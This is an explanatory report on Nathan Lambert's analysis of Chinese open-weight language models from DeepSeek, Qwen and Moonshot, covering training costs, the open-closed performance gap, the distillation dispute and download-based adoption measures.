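# Nathan Lambert on Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi

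## Nathan Lambert and the three Chinese labs he follows

Nathan Lambert is a machine-learning researcher who trains open language models and writes Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research. He began following Chinese AI labs before most Western readers had heard of any of them. This report mostly covers three of those labs: DeepSeek, which the hedge fund High-Flyer built; Qwen, the model group inside Alibaba's cloud division; and Moonshot AI, a start-up that makes the Kimi models. All three publish models that anyone can download.

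Lambert entered Berkeley's doctoral program in 2017 to study tiny mechanical devices and switched to AI once he got there, as he recalled in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*. He joined Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in May 2022, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, in October 2023. Lawfare's contributor page, *Nathan Lambert*, lists him as a post-training lead at Ai2. He worked there on Tülu and Olmo, models that Ai2 published together with their data and code, and left in mid-2026. By November he was giving talks as executive director of Trillium Labs, according to the slides of Lambert (2026), *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*. Lambert (2026), *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, describes Trillium as his new post-training non-profit.

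Lambert has a stake in what he covers. He builds open models and campaigns for American ones through the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models). According to PulseAugur's *AI Analyst Nathan Lambert Reframes Blog for Open Science Mission*, he has also disclosed advising agreements with Arcee AI, an American builder of open models, and Mercor, which supplies training data to AI labs. If anything, these interests give him a reason to praise the Chinese models rather than belittle them, since the better they look beside American open models, the more urgent his case for funding the American ones becomes, so his praise needs as much checking as his criticism.

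### Four terms

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguished open weights, which anyone can download and run, from open source, which adds the training data and code needed to replicate the model. He put DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi in the first group and Ai2's Olmo in the second. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source.

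Most of the large models here are mixtures of experts (MoE), which use only a few of their many blocks for each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, for any one token. The computation per token depends on the parameters used, but the memory needed depends on the total. Few people therefore own the hardware to run such a model, although anyone may download it.

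Lambert specializes in post-training. After its initial training on raw text, a model can only continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example answers, training it on human preferences, and using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems and gets a reward for answers verified as correct. Lambert's team coined the name for this last method in its Tülu 3 paper.

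A derivative is a published model that someone has trained further. Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders* (2025) includes an example from Skywork, a Singapore company that stopped training models from scratch and built its OR1 model on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. DeepSeek had made that model by fine-tuning a Qwen model on the outputs of its own R1, so OR1 builds on the work of two of the three labs.

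### How he follows releases

Lambert publishes fastest when he writes about a single model. According to his archive, his essay on DeepSeek R1 appeared one day after the model's release, and his essay on V3 two weeks after. When he writes that quickly, he relies on the lab's own technical report and scores, plus whatever use he has had time to make of the model.

The Artifacts Log, which he writes with Florian Brand of the start-up Prime Intellect, covers much more. Brand and Lambert (2025) write in *2025 Open Models Year in Review* that people upload 30,000 to 60,000 models to Hugging Face a month, of which the pair pick about 50. They also rank labs and record podcasts on the state of open models.

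In spring 2026 both men visited the labs. Interconnected (2026), a newsletter by someone else on the trip, dates it from April 26 to May 4. The blogger bayesiansapien (2026), in *Lambert*, summarized the essay Lambert wrote afterward, which described visits to six labs in 36 hours, including Moonshot, plus Alibaba's Beijing office. The visits were very short, and the hosts had an interest in the outcome. Another member of the group, in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, warned that the people they met were "doing their best to make a favorable impression." In April, Lambert was shocked that the labs seemed to buy hardly any training data from outside firms, but by July he was hearing of Chinese companies that wanted to buy it. In response, Brand said on their podcast that he would put error bars on what the labs had told them.

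### DeepSeek: the $5.6 million figure and the R1 recipe

DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024. Lambert used it as his everyday assistant for a week and found it very capable but shallow in character, and he did not expect to keep using it. DeepSeek impressed him with how much performance it had got out of each unit of computation and how much of its method it had published.

Lambert disputed the cost figure for DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek reported using 180,000 hours of GPU (AI chip) time per trillion tokens of text. Training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took 2.66 million hours, and the remaining stages brought the total to 2.79 million. At about $2 an hour, that comes to $5,576,000, which the programmer Simon Willison picked out as the most interesting detail of the release. Many readers took it for the cost of building a frontier model.

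Lambert replied in *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, on Interconnects. A lab tries its ideas on thousands of small runs before it commits to a large one, and he guessed that these experiments used two to four times the computation of the final run. Other projects also contributed to V3, including an early reasoning model that supplied training data. The report listed 139 technical authors, whose salaries were a further cost. Outsiders estimated that DeepSeek had the equivalent of 20,000 to 50,000 Nvidia A100 chips, far more than the 2,048 chips it used for this run. Lambert estimated that operating DeepSeek for a year cost closer to $500 million, though this was very uncertain because he did not know Chinese business costs.

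The objection is sound, but the two numbers measure different things. Even with his highest guess for the experiments, priced at the same $2 an hour, V3 comes to about $28 million. Nearly all of the half billion is the cost of running DeepSeek for a year, including chips, staff and other projects. DeepSeek also didn't cause the misreading. After a reader complained, Lambert added a note that the company's report explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments from its cost figure. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, independently reached a similar view, calling pre-training "a very narrow portion of the total cost" and putting DeepSeek's hardware spending to date well above $500 million.

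R1 followed on January 20, 2025. It was a reasoning model, one that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and OpenAI's o1 had shown a few months earlier that such models worked without explaining how to build one. For Lambert the news was the recipe. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025) he set it out step by step:

1. DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to the V3 base model, with no example answers. The result, R1-Zero, learned to reason at length but sometimes switched languages midway.
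2. It then fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand cleaned-up R1-Zero answers, to make the reasoning readable.
3. A large round of reinforcement learning followed, mostly rewarding correct answers to problems with checkable solutions.
4. DeepSeek had the model generate many answers, kept the good ones (about 600,000 on reasoning and 200,000 on general topics) and fine-tuned on those.
5. A last round of reinforcement learning mixed checkable problems with human preferences.

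R1's MIT license let anyone build on the model and train on its outputs. DeepSeek also charged $0.55 per million input tokens, roughly a 27th of o1's $15. Lambert wrote in a footnote that it would take substantial work to know how close R1 was to o1 in quality, and that if he had to choose, he would choose OpenAI. He also noted that DeepSeek had not released the training data, which he thought crucial.

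### Qwen: strength in small sizes

DeepSeek works on one main line of models, while Qwen publishes models for a wide range of users. The Qwen 3 release of April 2025 came in eight sizes, from 0.6 billion parameters, small enough for a phone, to 235 billion. Lambert listed the sizes in a passage quoted in lennxa's *Qwen 3*, and he called the release the new open standard in his own *Qwen 3* (Interconnects, 2025). Small models suit university labs, which cannot afford to experiment on large ones, and businesses that want a model that is cheap to adapt.

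Lambert's speed also led to an error in that essay. He first reported that Qwen had published base models, the versions before post-training, for the whole family. In fact, Qwen had withheld them for the 32-billion-parameter model and the large mixture-of-experts model, the two that mattered most to anyone working at scale. He corrected the essay within a week and flagged the error again in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, because researchers who study post-training need a base model to start from.

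In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast with Brand, Lambert said that Qwen's biggest models had never been as excellent as its small ones. He attributed this to focus, because a cloud company gains a lot from developers who start on a small Qwen model and later rent its servers, but he offered no figures to support this explanation. His assessment of the models has held up well. Willison (2026) reported in August that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, one point behind DeepSeek V4 Pro and behind Zhipu's GLM-5.2, a model 28 times its size.

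### Kimi K2 and the second "DeepSeek moment"

Moonshot kept its first models closed. It released Kimi K2, an open model, on July 11, 2025. K2 had a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active per token, and did not write out long reasoning before answering. Lambert judged it the best open model available "by a clear margin" and particularly strong at coding. In Interconnects' *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal*, he argued that R1 had been "more of a prequel than a one-off fluke," that DeepSeek was far from the only Chinese lab able to produce such a model, and that the West was falling further behind on open models.

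The training figures support him on the first point. K2, which a second Chinese company released seven months after V3, beat V3 on several benchmarks with about 9% less training computation, estimated roughly by multiplying active parameters by training tokens.

Whether K2 was a "moment" depends on whether the word requires reaching people who had never thought about AI labs, as R1 did. Lambert expected a slower response to K2 because R1 had been the first model to show ordinary users its reasoning, and because the public already knew that a final training run can be cheap. (He specified the *final run*, which was also the subject of the $5 million figure he had spent January putting in context.) The specialist press did respond, and within two weeks *Nature* ran a news item by Gibney (2025), *'Another DeepSeek moment'*. By November Lambert thought all three labs were "becoming household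 names," in a passage that Willison (2025) reposted, and he added that each had "seasons" of its best releases.

### The rankings

In summer 2025 Interconnects ranked 19 Chinese labs by the quality and quantity of their contributions to the open ecosystem. It said the ranking was "not a list of raw ability," so a strong lab that published little would rank low. ByteDance, admired for its research papers, was in the fourth of five groups. Two later lists changed the order at the top.

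| List | Top tier | Second tier |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025, Chinese labs | DeepSeek, Qwen | Moonshot, Zhipu |
| December 2025, all countries | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot | Zhipu, MiniMax |
| July 2026, on the podcast | Moonshot, Zhipu | DeepSeek, Qwen |

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is a spin-off of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Its rise, with Moonshot's, looks like a changing of the guard, but I would not put too much weight on the last row. The December list still ranked labs by their contributions over the year. In July the hosts redid the top of the list in a few minutes at the end of a recording, without restating the criterion, after a conversation mostly about how well the models perform. The timing also favored Moonshot, which had announced Kimi K3 the week before, and Zhipu, which had released GLM-5.2 in June, while DeepSeek and Qwen each had a large model on the way.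 The lead may instead change in "seasons" as labs release new models.

### Why the labs publish their weights

Lambert thinks Chinese openness started with the companies, though Western commentary often treats it as state strategy. In *On China's open source AI trajectory* (Interconnects, 2025), he wrote that AI was probably a fringe issue for Beijing until DeepSeek's breakthrough, and that the labs likely chose openness to catch up with American rivals and win as many users as possible quickly. Customers who would hesitate to pay an unfamiliar Chinese firm for access can download the model and try it.

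This is an inference, and Lambert hedged it, but the order of events is consistent with it. Moonshot and StepFun, another start-up, both switched from closed to open releases after R1 showed how much attention an open model could attract. Premier Li Qiang publicly supported open-source models in March 2025. By the time the government approved the full text of its "AI+" plan, which encourages such models, on July 31, the labs were already releasing them. Lambert also acknowledged the state's power. He pointed to its crackdown on large technology companies in late 2020 and wrote that Beijing could control the AI ecosystem if it wanted to. His argument is about where the policy of open releases came from, and it leaves open who decides whether that policy continues.

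That second question became more pressing in July 2026. Axios, in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), expected Xi Jinping to set out Beijing's AI priorities at a conference in Shanghai. Lambert says Xi used the speech to commit directly to openness and open source as a strategy, without giving much detail. Around the same time, Qwen announced that its next big model would have open weights, which Lambert called a big change. Whatever its origin, openness is now state policy as well as company policy, and a lab that wanted to close its models would have to take that into account.

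The companies still seem to set their own terms. Brand wondered on the podcast whether the speech would push MiniMax, which had been tightening its licenses, back toward fully open ones. The licenses Lambert listed in his October lecture suggest that other companies remained commercially cautious after the speech. Kimi K3's license requires a separate agreement from businesses that sell access to the model above a $20 million threshold. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT license in June, but for GLM-5.3 in August it added a security review for the largest companies.

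## How far the Chinese models trail the best closed ones, and why

Lambert measures in months how far an open model trails the closed frontier. He finds the most recent closed model that the open model beats on a benchmark and counts the time since that closed model came out. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *Podcast #21*, applied this method to Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon had released the day before, on December 1. Ergo scores about 38 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Lambert said that the most recent closed model it beats is GPT-5.5, and that Ergo is therefore six months behind.

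The dates give a longer gap than Lambert's. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) is dated April 23, a little over seven months before Ergo. Lambert counted back to about June 2, so he may have started from the next closed release, the first that Ergo fails to beat, but that isn't the rule he stated. In the SemiAnalysis article *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put the average time between OpenAI and Anthropic releases at 51 days, so starting one release later can shorten the gap by more than a month and a half. The difference matters here because Lambert put Chinese open models four to six months behind and American ones eight to nine, and he was excited that Ergo seemed to be the first American model about as close as the Chinese ones. At seven months, it falls between the two groups.

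Release dates also understate the gap, because closed labs may finish a model long before they sell it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished GPT-4's training 218 days before its release. Open models now have a delay too. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 eleven days before the date it set for releasing the weights, and Lambert thought outsiders might need another month before they could train so large a model further at scale.

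### Lambert's estimates from K2 Thinking to Ergo

In November 2025 Moonshot released K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of Kimi K2. It beat the leading closed models on some benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed ahead on many others. In Interconnects' *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking*, Lambert said that, if forced to choose, he would put the gap at "4-6+ months". He was counting models that the closed labs had trained but not released, so the figure isn't quite comparable with his later ones.

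Three months later, in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) described the gap as steady at about six months and thought a lag of six to nine months was by far the most likely future. He was already surprised that the gap wasn't larger, because he and many others had expected the top American labs' far greater computing power, data and money to widen it. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he still thought American closed labs would clearly draw ahead. He also expected Chinese open-weight labs to have trouble raising money, perhaps before the end of the year, with the effects on their models appearing three to nine months later. That timetable runs well into 2027, so the funding prediction remains untested.

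Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, came out on July 16, 2026, and ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from the "debated 6-9 months." On the podcast the following week, he admitted that he had expected the gap to grow as training became more expensive, and that it seemed to be "going the opposite direction." Brand had reread his and Lambert's joint forecast for the year, which said that the gap would stay within a few months, and said they were lucky not to have given a specific number.

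By December Lambert was again estimating that the Chinese models trailed by four to six months. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, had found an average lag of four months between January and late May 2026, before K3. Its researchers combine many benchmarks into a single index. For each day, they take the best open model and find the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This rule favors open models, because a near tie counts as catching up. When Epoch AI required the open model to score strictly higher, which is closer to Lambert's rule, the lag rose to six months, matching his February figure.

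Epoch AI's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the gap had grown slightly by its measure. Brand and Lambert (2026) reported in May, in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had also found the gap widening in its assessment of DeepSeek V4. Lambert may therefore have conceded a little too much in July, a week after an unusually strong release. His expectation of an obvious and growing lead failed on the index he used most, but the Epoch AI and CAISI measurements are compatible with a modestly growing lead.

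### How the answer depends on the test

Moonshot announced K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in late October 2026. It ranked about fourth on the Artificial Analysis index at the time, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Within days, Artificial Analysis replaced the index with version 5, which placed the same model behind eight closed ones. Version 5 drew a quarter of its score from each of four areas (office-style knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge) and relied more on tests whose questions are secret.

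Signs of this had appeared in Moonshot's own announcement, where K3.1 Pro trailed GPT-6 Astra by about 20 points on a test of scientific work. Brand thought the old index consisted mostly of short tasks with a stated goal. K3.1 Pro did less well on longer tests, where a model has to explore before the form of the solution is clear. He suspected its reinforcement learning had rewarded reaching known goals more than exploring.

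Lambert's reaction to version 5 was mixed. In an October 28 essay, he wrote that the old index had made open models look better than they were, but that reports of their demise were greatly overstated. He thought they would stay competitive in coding, where demand is most proven, and expected them to improve on the new index within one release cycle. He had some reservations about secret tests because outsiders can't find the mistakes in them. Still, the change bears out his bet in February that the index didn't represent the true frontier.

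Other tests show the same pattern. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compares nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose data developers can't see. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* covers two narrower tests, one of cybersecurity skills and one of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Test | How far open models trail |
|---|---|
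| Epoch AI's general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months |

The difference between scores on public and private tests suggests that open labs tailor their training more to tests they can see. Lambert partly agrees. He thinks Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmark scores than American labs do, because being seen as close behind the frontier helps them raise money and win users. But he considers it naive to say that their models are good only at tests.

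Lambert distinguishes a model's score from its robustness on unfamiliar work. He holds that closed models are generally more useful than open ones with similar scores, especially for someone who brings a new problem every hour. As examples, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that open models handled long inputs less well, needed a fresh start more often during long tasks, and were very far behind on a few unusual benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Brand noticed something similar when he used K3 at work. K3 wrote simpler, more readable code than OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, but missed unusual cases that Codex caught. Overall, he placed it around GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, released roughly four and three months before K3.

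An argument based on qualities that benchmarks miss is hard to refute, and Lambert describes those qualities as hard to measure. But the private tests give the argument some support, as does the experience at SemiAnalysis. Cloutier and colleagues there preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though K3 may score higher on their own set of benchmarks. They partly credited Anthropic's products, such as Claude Code, which a comparison of models alone leaves out.

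Cloutier and colleagues also suggest why the gap opens and closes. A closed lab finds a new kind of ability and jumps ahead, then other labs work out how it did so, and scores on that period's benchmarks approach the maximum. By their count, open models needed eight and a half months to match the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, and between five and six to match the first strong agents. They see the catch-up time halving with each period. That trend rests on only three points, and Brand helped choose the benchmarks, so it is not fully independent of Lambert's circle. But their explanation fits what happened in October, when Artificial Analysis moved its index toward newer kinds of work and the closed models' lead reappeared.

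### The dispute over distillation

A common explanation for the small gap is that Chinese labs copy. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, is a standard technique. It becomes adversarial when a lab uses a closed model's outputs against its maker's terms. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* quotes the company's statement that competitors can gain powerful capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of independent development. Anthropic published a post on its defenses in October 2026, and OpenAI published one on combating adversarial distillation in November.

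Both companies compete with the labs in question, but Lambert accepts that some Chinese labs get around the limits of closed models to obtain reasoning that the makers keep hidden. He thinks the makers should be able to stop them, but he disputes how much this copying helps.

In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says that distillation helps mainly with supervised fine-tuning, where a lab might train its model on around a million example answers. Answers copied from American models are most valuable when the lab enters a field where American labs are far ahead, such as research-level physics, because they give its model a starting point. They also explain why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude. Fine-tuning is followed by a long stretch of further training, especially reinforcement learning. Lambert concludes that distillation matters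 less than it used to because this later stage now accounts for more of the final performance.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, drew the opposite conclusion in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* By Lambert's account, Thompson argued that distillation becomes more important as reinforcement learning grows, because a lab can have the strongest closed models grade its own model's attempts. Lambert replied that a large run involves tens of millions of attempts, recalling a figure of 20 to 40 million for the final run at Thinking Machines, an American start-up. He said that sending them all to Claude Fable or GPT-5.6 would be very expensive and delay training, and that the grades might be no better than those from a model the lab had built for the purpose. Brand added that a grader should ideally run on the same chips as the training, or very near them.

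The argument about cost depends on how long the attempts are. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens of data from Claude. Grading 20 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would mean sending a closed model about 200 billion tokens, twice that estimate. At 100,000 tokens each, a plausible length for work with many steps, the total would be 2 trillion, or twenty times the estimate. Grading a whole run this way therefore looks impractical for long tasks, but less clearly so for short ones. Thompson's claim also has some basis. Lambert acknowledges Anthropic's report that DeepSeek and others had used its models in a process resembling reinforcement learning, but he says the samples were few, probably enough for an experiment or to start building their own grader.

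More surprisingly, Lambert says the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The leading open datasets of reasoning examples come from QwQ-32B, an old Qwen model. Researchers have tried many times to improve on them with answers from stronger models, mostly without success. He says he doesn't know whether Claude's hidden reasoning would have made Olmo, the model he used to work on, any smarter. This is good evidence about open research but weaker evidence about Moonshot or Zhipu, which have more computing power and may have solved the problem without publishing how. Lambert said he would love the Chinese labs to explain how they make it work.

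Thompson also argues that American makers of open models produce worse models because they obey the closed labs' terms. Gruber (2026) quotes his remark that they end up "distilling the distillation" by learning from Chinese models instead. Lambert notes that Nvidia's Nemotron models did come in large part from Chinese open models. But he and Brand draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that if copying were enough, anyone could catch up with GLM-5.2 or K3 by training on their outputs, and nobody had. That is a fair answer to the claim that copying explains everything, but copying could still save a lab a lot of time and money.

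Epoch AI gives distillation more weight than Lambert does. It finds this the most convincing of the explanations it considers, because training on a stronger model's outputs could make a lab's computing power go several times further. DeepSeek's own experiments show that distilling R1 takes only about four billion tokens. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1. Epoch AI also agrees with Lambert that a lab still has to do its own reinforcement learning, and it doubts that distillation could make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power.

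Lambert's position has changed. In February he wrote that constant distillation probably accounted for a large part of the catching up, although it seemed to matter less with the rise of reinforcement learning. In July he wrote that adversarial distillation had contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree," and that this should be clear from looking at the model. But a model's quality doesn't show how it was trained. Release dates are better evidence. Fable 5 probably came out too late for its outputs to be used in training K3, but earlier Claude and GPT models came out in time. Brand pointed out that a proper measurement of distillation's effect is unlikely, because a lab that published one would have to describe how it had obtained the data.

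### Whether Chinese labs get more from their capital

Even if copying helped a great deal, it doesn't fully explain how close the Chinese models come. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Lambert argues that Chinese labs are "far more capital efficient," meaning that they build better models with the same amount of money. He thinks this could be the greatest strength an AI industry can have, and that K3 should make most people think China is more likely to take the lead outright. To illustrate the stakes on the podcast, he made up costs for the next generation of models, $10 billion for Anthropic and $4 billion for Moonshot.

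Some direct evidence supports Lambert. Moonshot says that changes to K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computation into performance. Researchers also cost less. Epoch AI estimates that junior salaries are $100,000 to $200,000 a year at DeepSeek, against roughly $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. But American labs improve their methods too, and Epoch AI sees no reason to expect labs with less computing power to find such improvements faster.

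The main alternative explanation is that following takes fewer resources than leading. A Moonshot engineer told Lambert this, and he accepts that it is probably a big part of the answer. After OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked, several labs built their own within months, some with several times less computation. But MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computation for experiments than for final training runs, so they haven't been able to skip the research. Lambert has also suggested that followers buy training environments, the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning, at a steep discount after American labs have paid full price. That is hard to reconcile with what he found on a visit to China a week later, when the labs seemed to buy hardly any outside data.

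Two other explanations concern how much computing power the labs have. Chinese companies serve far fewer customers, so they can use more of their chips for training. This advantage shrinks as they gain customers, and demand for K3 was so heavy that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers. Lambert also believes that access to restricted chips, through smuggling or data centers in countries such as Malaysia, had increased massively in the six to nine months before K3. Brand added that Chinese chips were becoming usable, and that the delivery company Meituan appeared to have trained its latest LongCat model entirely on them. There are no public figures for any of this. To the extent it is true, the labs have more computing power than outsiders estimate and are less efficient than they appear.

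The low cost of catching up can't fully explain the Chinese labs' progress, however, because every follower benefits from it. Google and Meta have far more money than Moonshot, yet Lambert ranked both below it in July. He also ranked it above Elon Musk's xAI, which had distilled from OpenAI, as Musk partly admitted in court. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said in November that Moonshot's people were probably as skilled as those at the American labs but lacked computing power and reach. Lambert's case is therefore strongest when he compares the Chinese labs with other companies that are trying to catch up. The Chinese labs have mostly followed so far, and to take an outright lead they would have to be more efficient than Anthropic and OpenAI at work nobody has done before.

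## Who uses the models, and how Lambert measures it

A model's distance from the frontier is a poor guide to how many people use it. "Adoption" can mean that people download a model, train derivatives from it, or send it text through an online service, or that companies build it into their products and daily work. Public data cover the first three, but outsiders learn about company use mostly from announcements, leaks and anecdotes.

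### Downloads, derivatives and tokens

Most of Lambert's figures come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, April 2026), which covers about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. It leaves out image generators and the small models that only sort or index text, because people download some of these in huge numbers with little effect on the technology. Hugging Face hosts nearly three million models, but according to theCUBE Research 1.5% of them account for 99.2% of downloads, so a short list can cover much of the activity. For the leading organizations, Lambert and Brand obtained older monthly records from Hugging Face. Since July 2025, their own program has recorded every public model's download total daily.

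By March 2026 the Chinese models on the list had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, the American ones 723 million and the European ones 163 million. A year earlier the United States had led China by 177 million to 97 million, and China moved ahead in late July 2025. Qwen had 942 million downloads, about 82% of the Chinese total. The other Chinese labs together had roughly 208 million, less than a third of the American figure.

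Derivatives are even more concentrated. People who upload a model to Hugging Face can tag the model they started from. Lambert and Brand count tagged models with more than five downloads, excluding copies converted only to run on a home computer. The share of new derivatives built on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Qwen had 69%, leaving about one percentage point for DeepSeek, Moonshot and every other Chinese lab. Qwen 3.5 came out that month, so the figure may be a high point, but Qwen's share had been at least 40% since May 2025.

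The token figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many models. It gave Lambert and Brand data on the ten most used open models for each month. The Chinese share of those models' tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Large models lead on this measure. DeepSeek had 31.1% in January, and MiMo-V2-Flash, which the phone maker Xiaomi had released only the month before, had 27.2%. DeepSeek alone had reached 75.6% in June 2025, more than the combined Chinese share in January. Most of the shift in share had therefore happened by June, although Lambert and Brand write that the gap grew drastically toward the end of 2025.

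In August 2026 Lambert and Brand moved the download and derivative counts to a dashboard that updates daily, which they announced in Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*. Hugging Face published its own report the same month. According to Constellation Research, that report counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 2.6 times as many as Meta's models have, with around 200 more appearing each day. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported over 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's open models in six months, against 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's so far that year. Lambert and Brand had counted 154 million Qwen downloads in February, and six months at that rate would be less than a billion. The 3 billion figure probably includes many models that they leave out. Alibaba also claimed more than 300,000 derivatives,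 about twice Hugging Face's number. Qwen leads on all of these counts, but the size of its lead varies widely between them.

### Small models, large models and RAM

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, and Qwen has 44% of those downloads. DeepSeek has 47% of downloads above 250 billion parameters, the only size class where Qwen doesn't have a significant lead. In February 2026, people downloaded six small Qwen 3 models 32.9 million times, about as often as all models from Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. In Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, Lambert wrote that adoption of models from newer labs such as Moonshot looked "like a rounding error." Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, had 11.7 million downloads by late May, while one two-billion-parameter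 Qwen model had 207 million.

Comparing a trillion-parameter model with one that fits on a phone isn't very informative, so Lambert devised the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM), which compares a model with others of similar size at the same age:

$$\mathrm{RAM}(m,t)=\frac{D(m,t)}{C_{10}(b,t)}$$

D is the number of downloads that model m has t days after its release. C₁₀ is the number that the tenth-ranked model in the same size class, b, had at that age. Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days, and C₁₀ for models of one to five billion parameters was 500,000, so its score is 4.8. A model with a score above 1 is on course for the top ten of its class.

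Lambert avoided averages because one very popular model can distort them. Lambert (2026), in *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)*, gives the example of a Qwen model whose 50.5 million downloads raised the 30-day average for its class almost tenfold. That first version of the metric, from January, divided a model's downloads by the median for the top ten models. The later version, used in the table, divides by the tenth-ranked figure. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable. With the same ten million downloads, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 40 at 90 days under the January version and about 22 under the later one.

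| Model | Size class (parameters) | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100–250 billion | 19.2 | 13.1 | 21.7 | 20.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | over 250 billion | 1.6 | 6.4 | 9.6 | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | over 250 billion | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | over 250 billion | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | – |

Kimi was gaining users, which is visible in the scores but not in the totals. K2 Thinking stayed near the cutoff, while K2.5 started slowly but reached nearly ten times the cutoff after three months.

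OpenAI's GPT-OSS is a partial exception to Chinese dominance. OpenAI released only two models in that family, and by late May 2026 the larger one had 37.8 million downloads, against 24.8 million for DeepSeek R1, the most downloaded model above 250 billion parameters. The smaller one led its own class with 68.3 million. The larger model's score partly reflects weak competition, because four of the ten most downloaded models in its class were Mistral models from 2024. But the raw download numbers are still high, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, another American model, also started strongly. An American company can evidently win users fast with one or two good models, even if no company is close to matching Qwen's whole range.

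DeepSeek V3.2 scored low because most of its downloads came after its first 90 days. Lambert and Brand describe the model as underperforming, and it had only 648,000 downloads at 90 days. By May 23, when it was not yet 180 days old, it had 16 million and ranked fourth in its class by total downloads, so more than 15 million came in under three months. K2 Thinking's figures imply a 180-day cutoff of about 1.1 million downloads, and on that basis V3.2 was on course for a score of about 15.

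Lambert built RAM to tell within 30 to 90 days whether a model would define the ecosystem. Either it missed V3.2 or most of those later downloads weren't real adoption. A few automated systems repeatedly fetching the same files could produce such a jump, and so could companies that took months to test a very large model before using it. The public download counts don't show which of these happened.

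### How far to trust the counts

Hugging Face counts a download each time someone requests a model's files. Automated testing software may add thousands of downloads without anyone using the model. A cloud company that copies Kimi K2.5 once and serves it to a million customers may add only one. Both errors make small models look more widely used relative to large ones. Qwen's lead over Kimi and DeepSeek in actual use is almost certainly smaller than its lead in downloads.

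Lambert and Brand also changed how they handled unusual spikes in the data. They removed them up to July 10, 2025, but added the unfiltered counts from August onward. China overtook the United States between those dates, and some of its later growth may consist of spikes that they would previously have removed.

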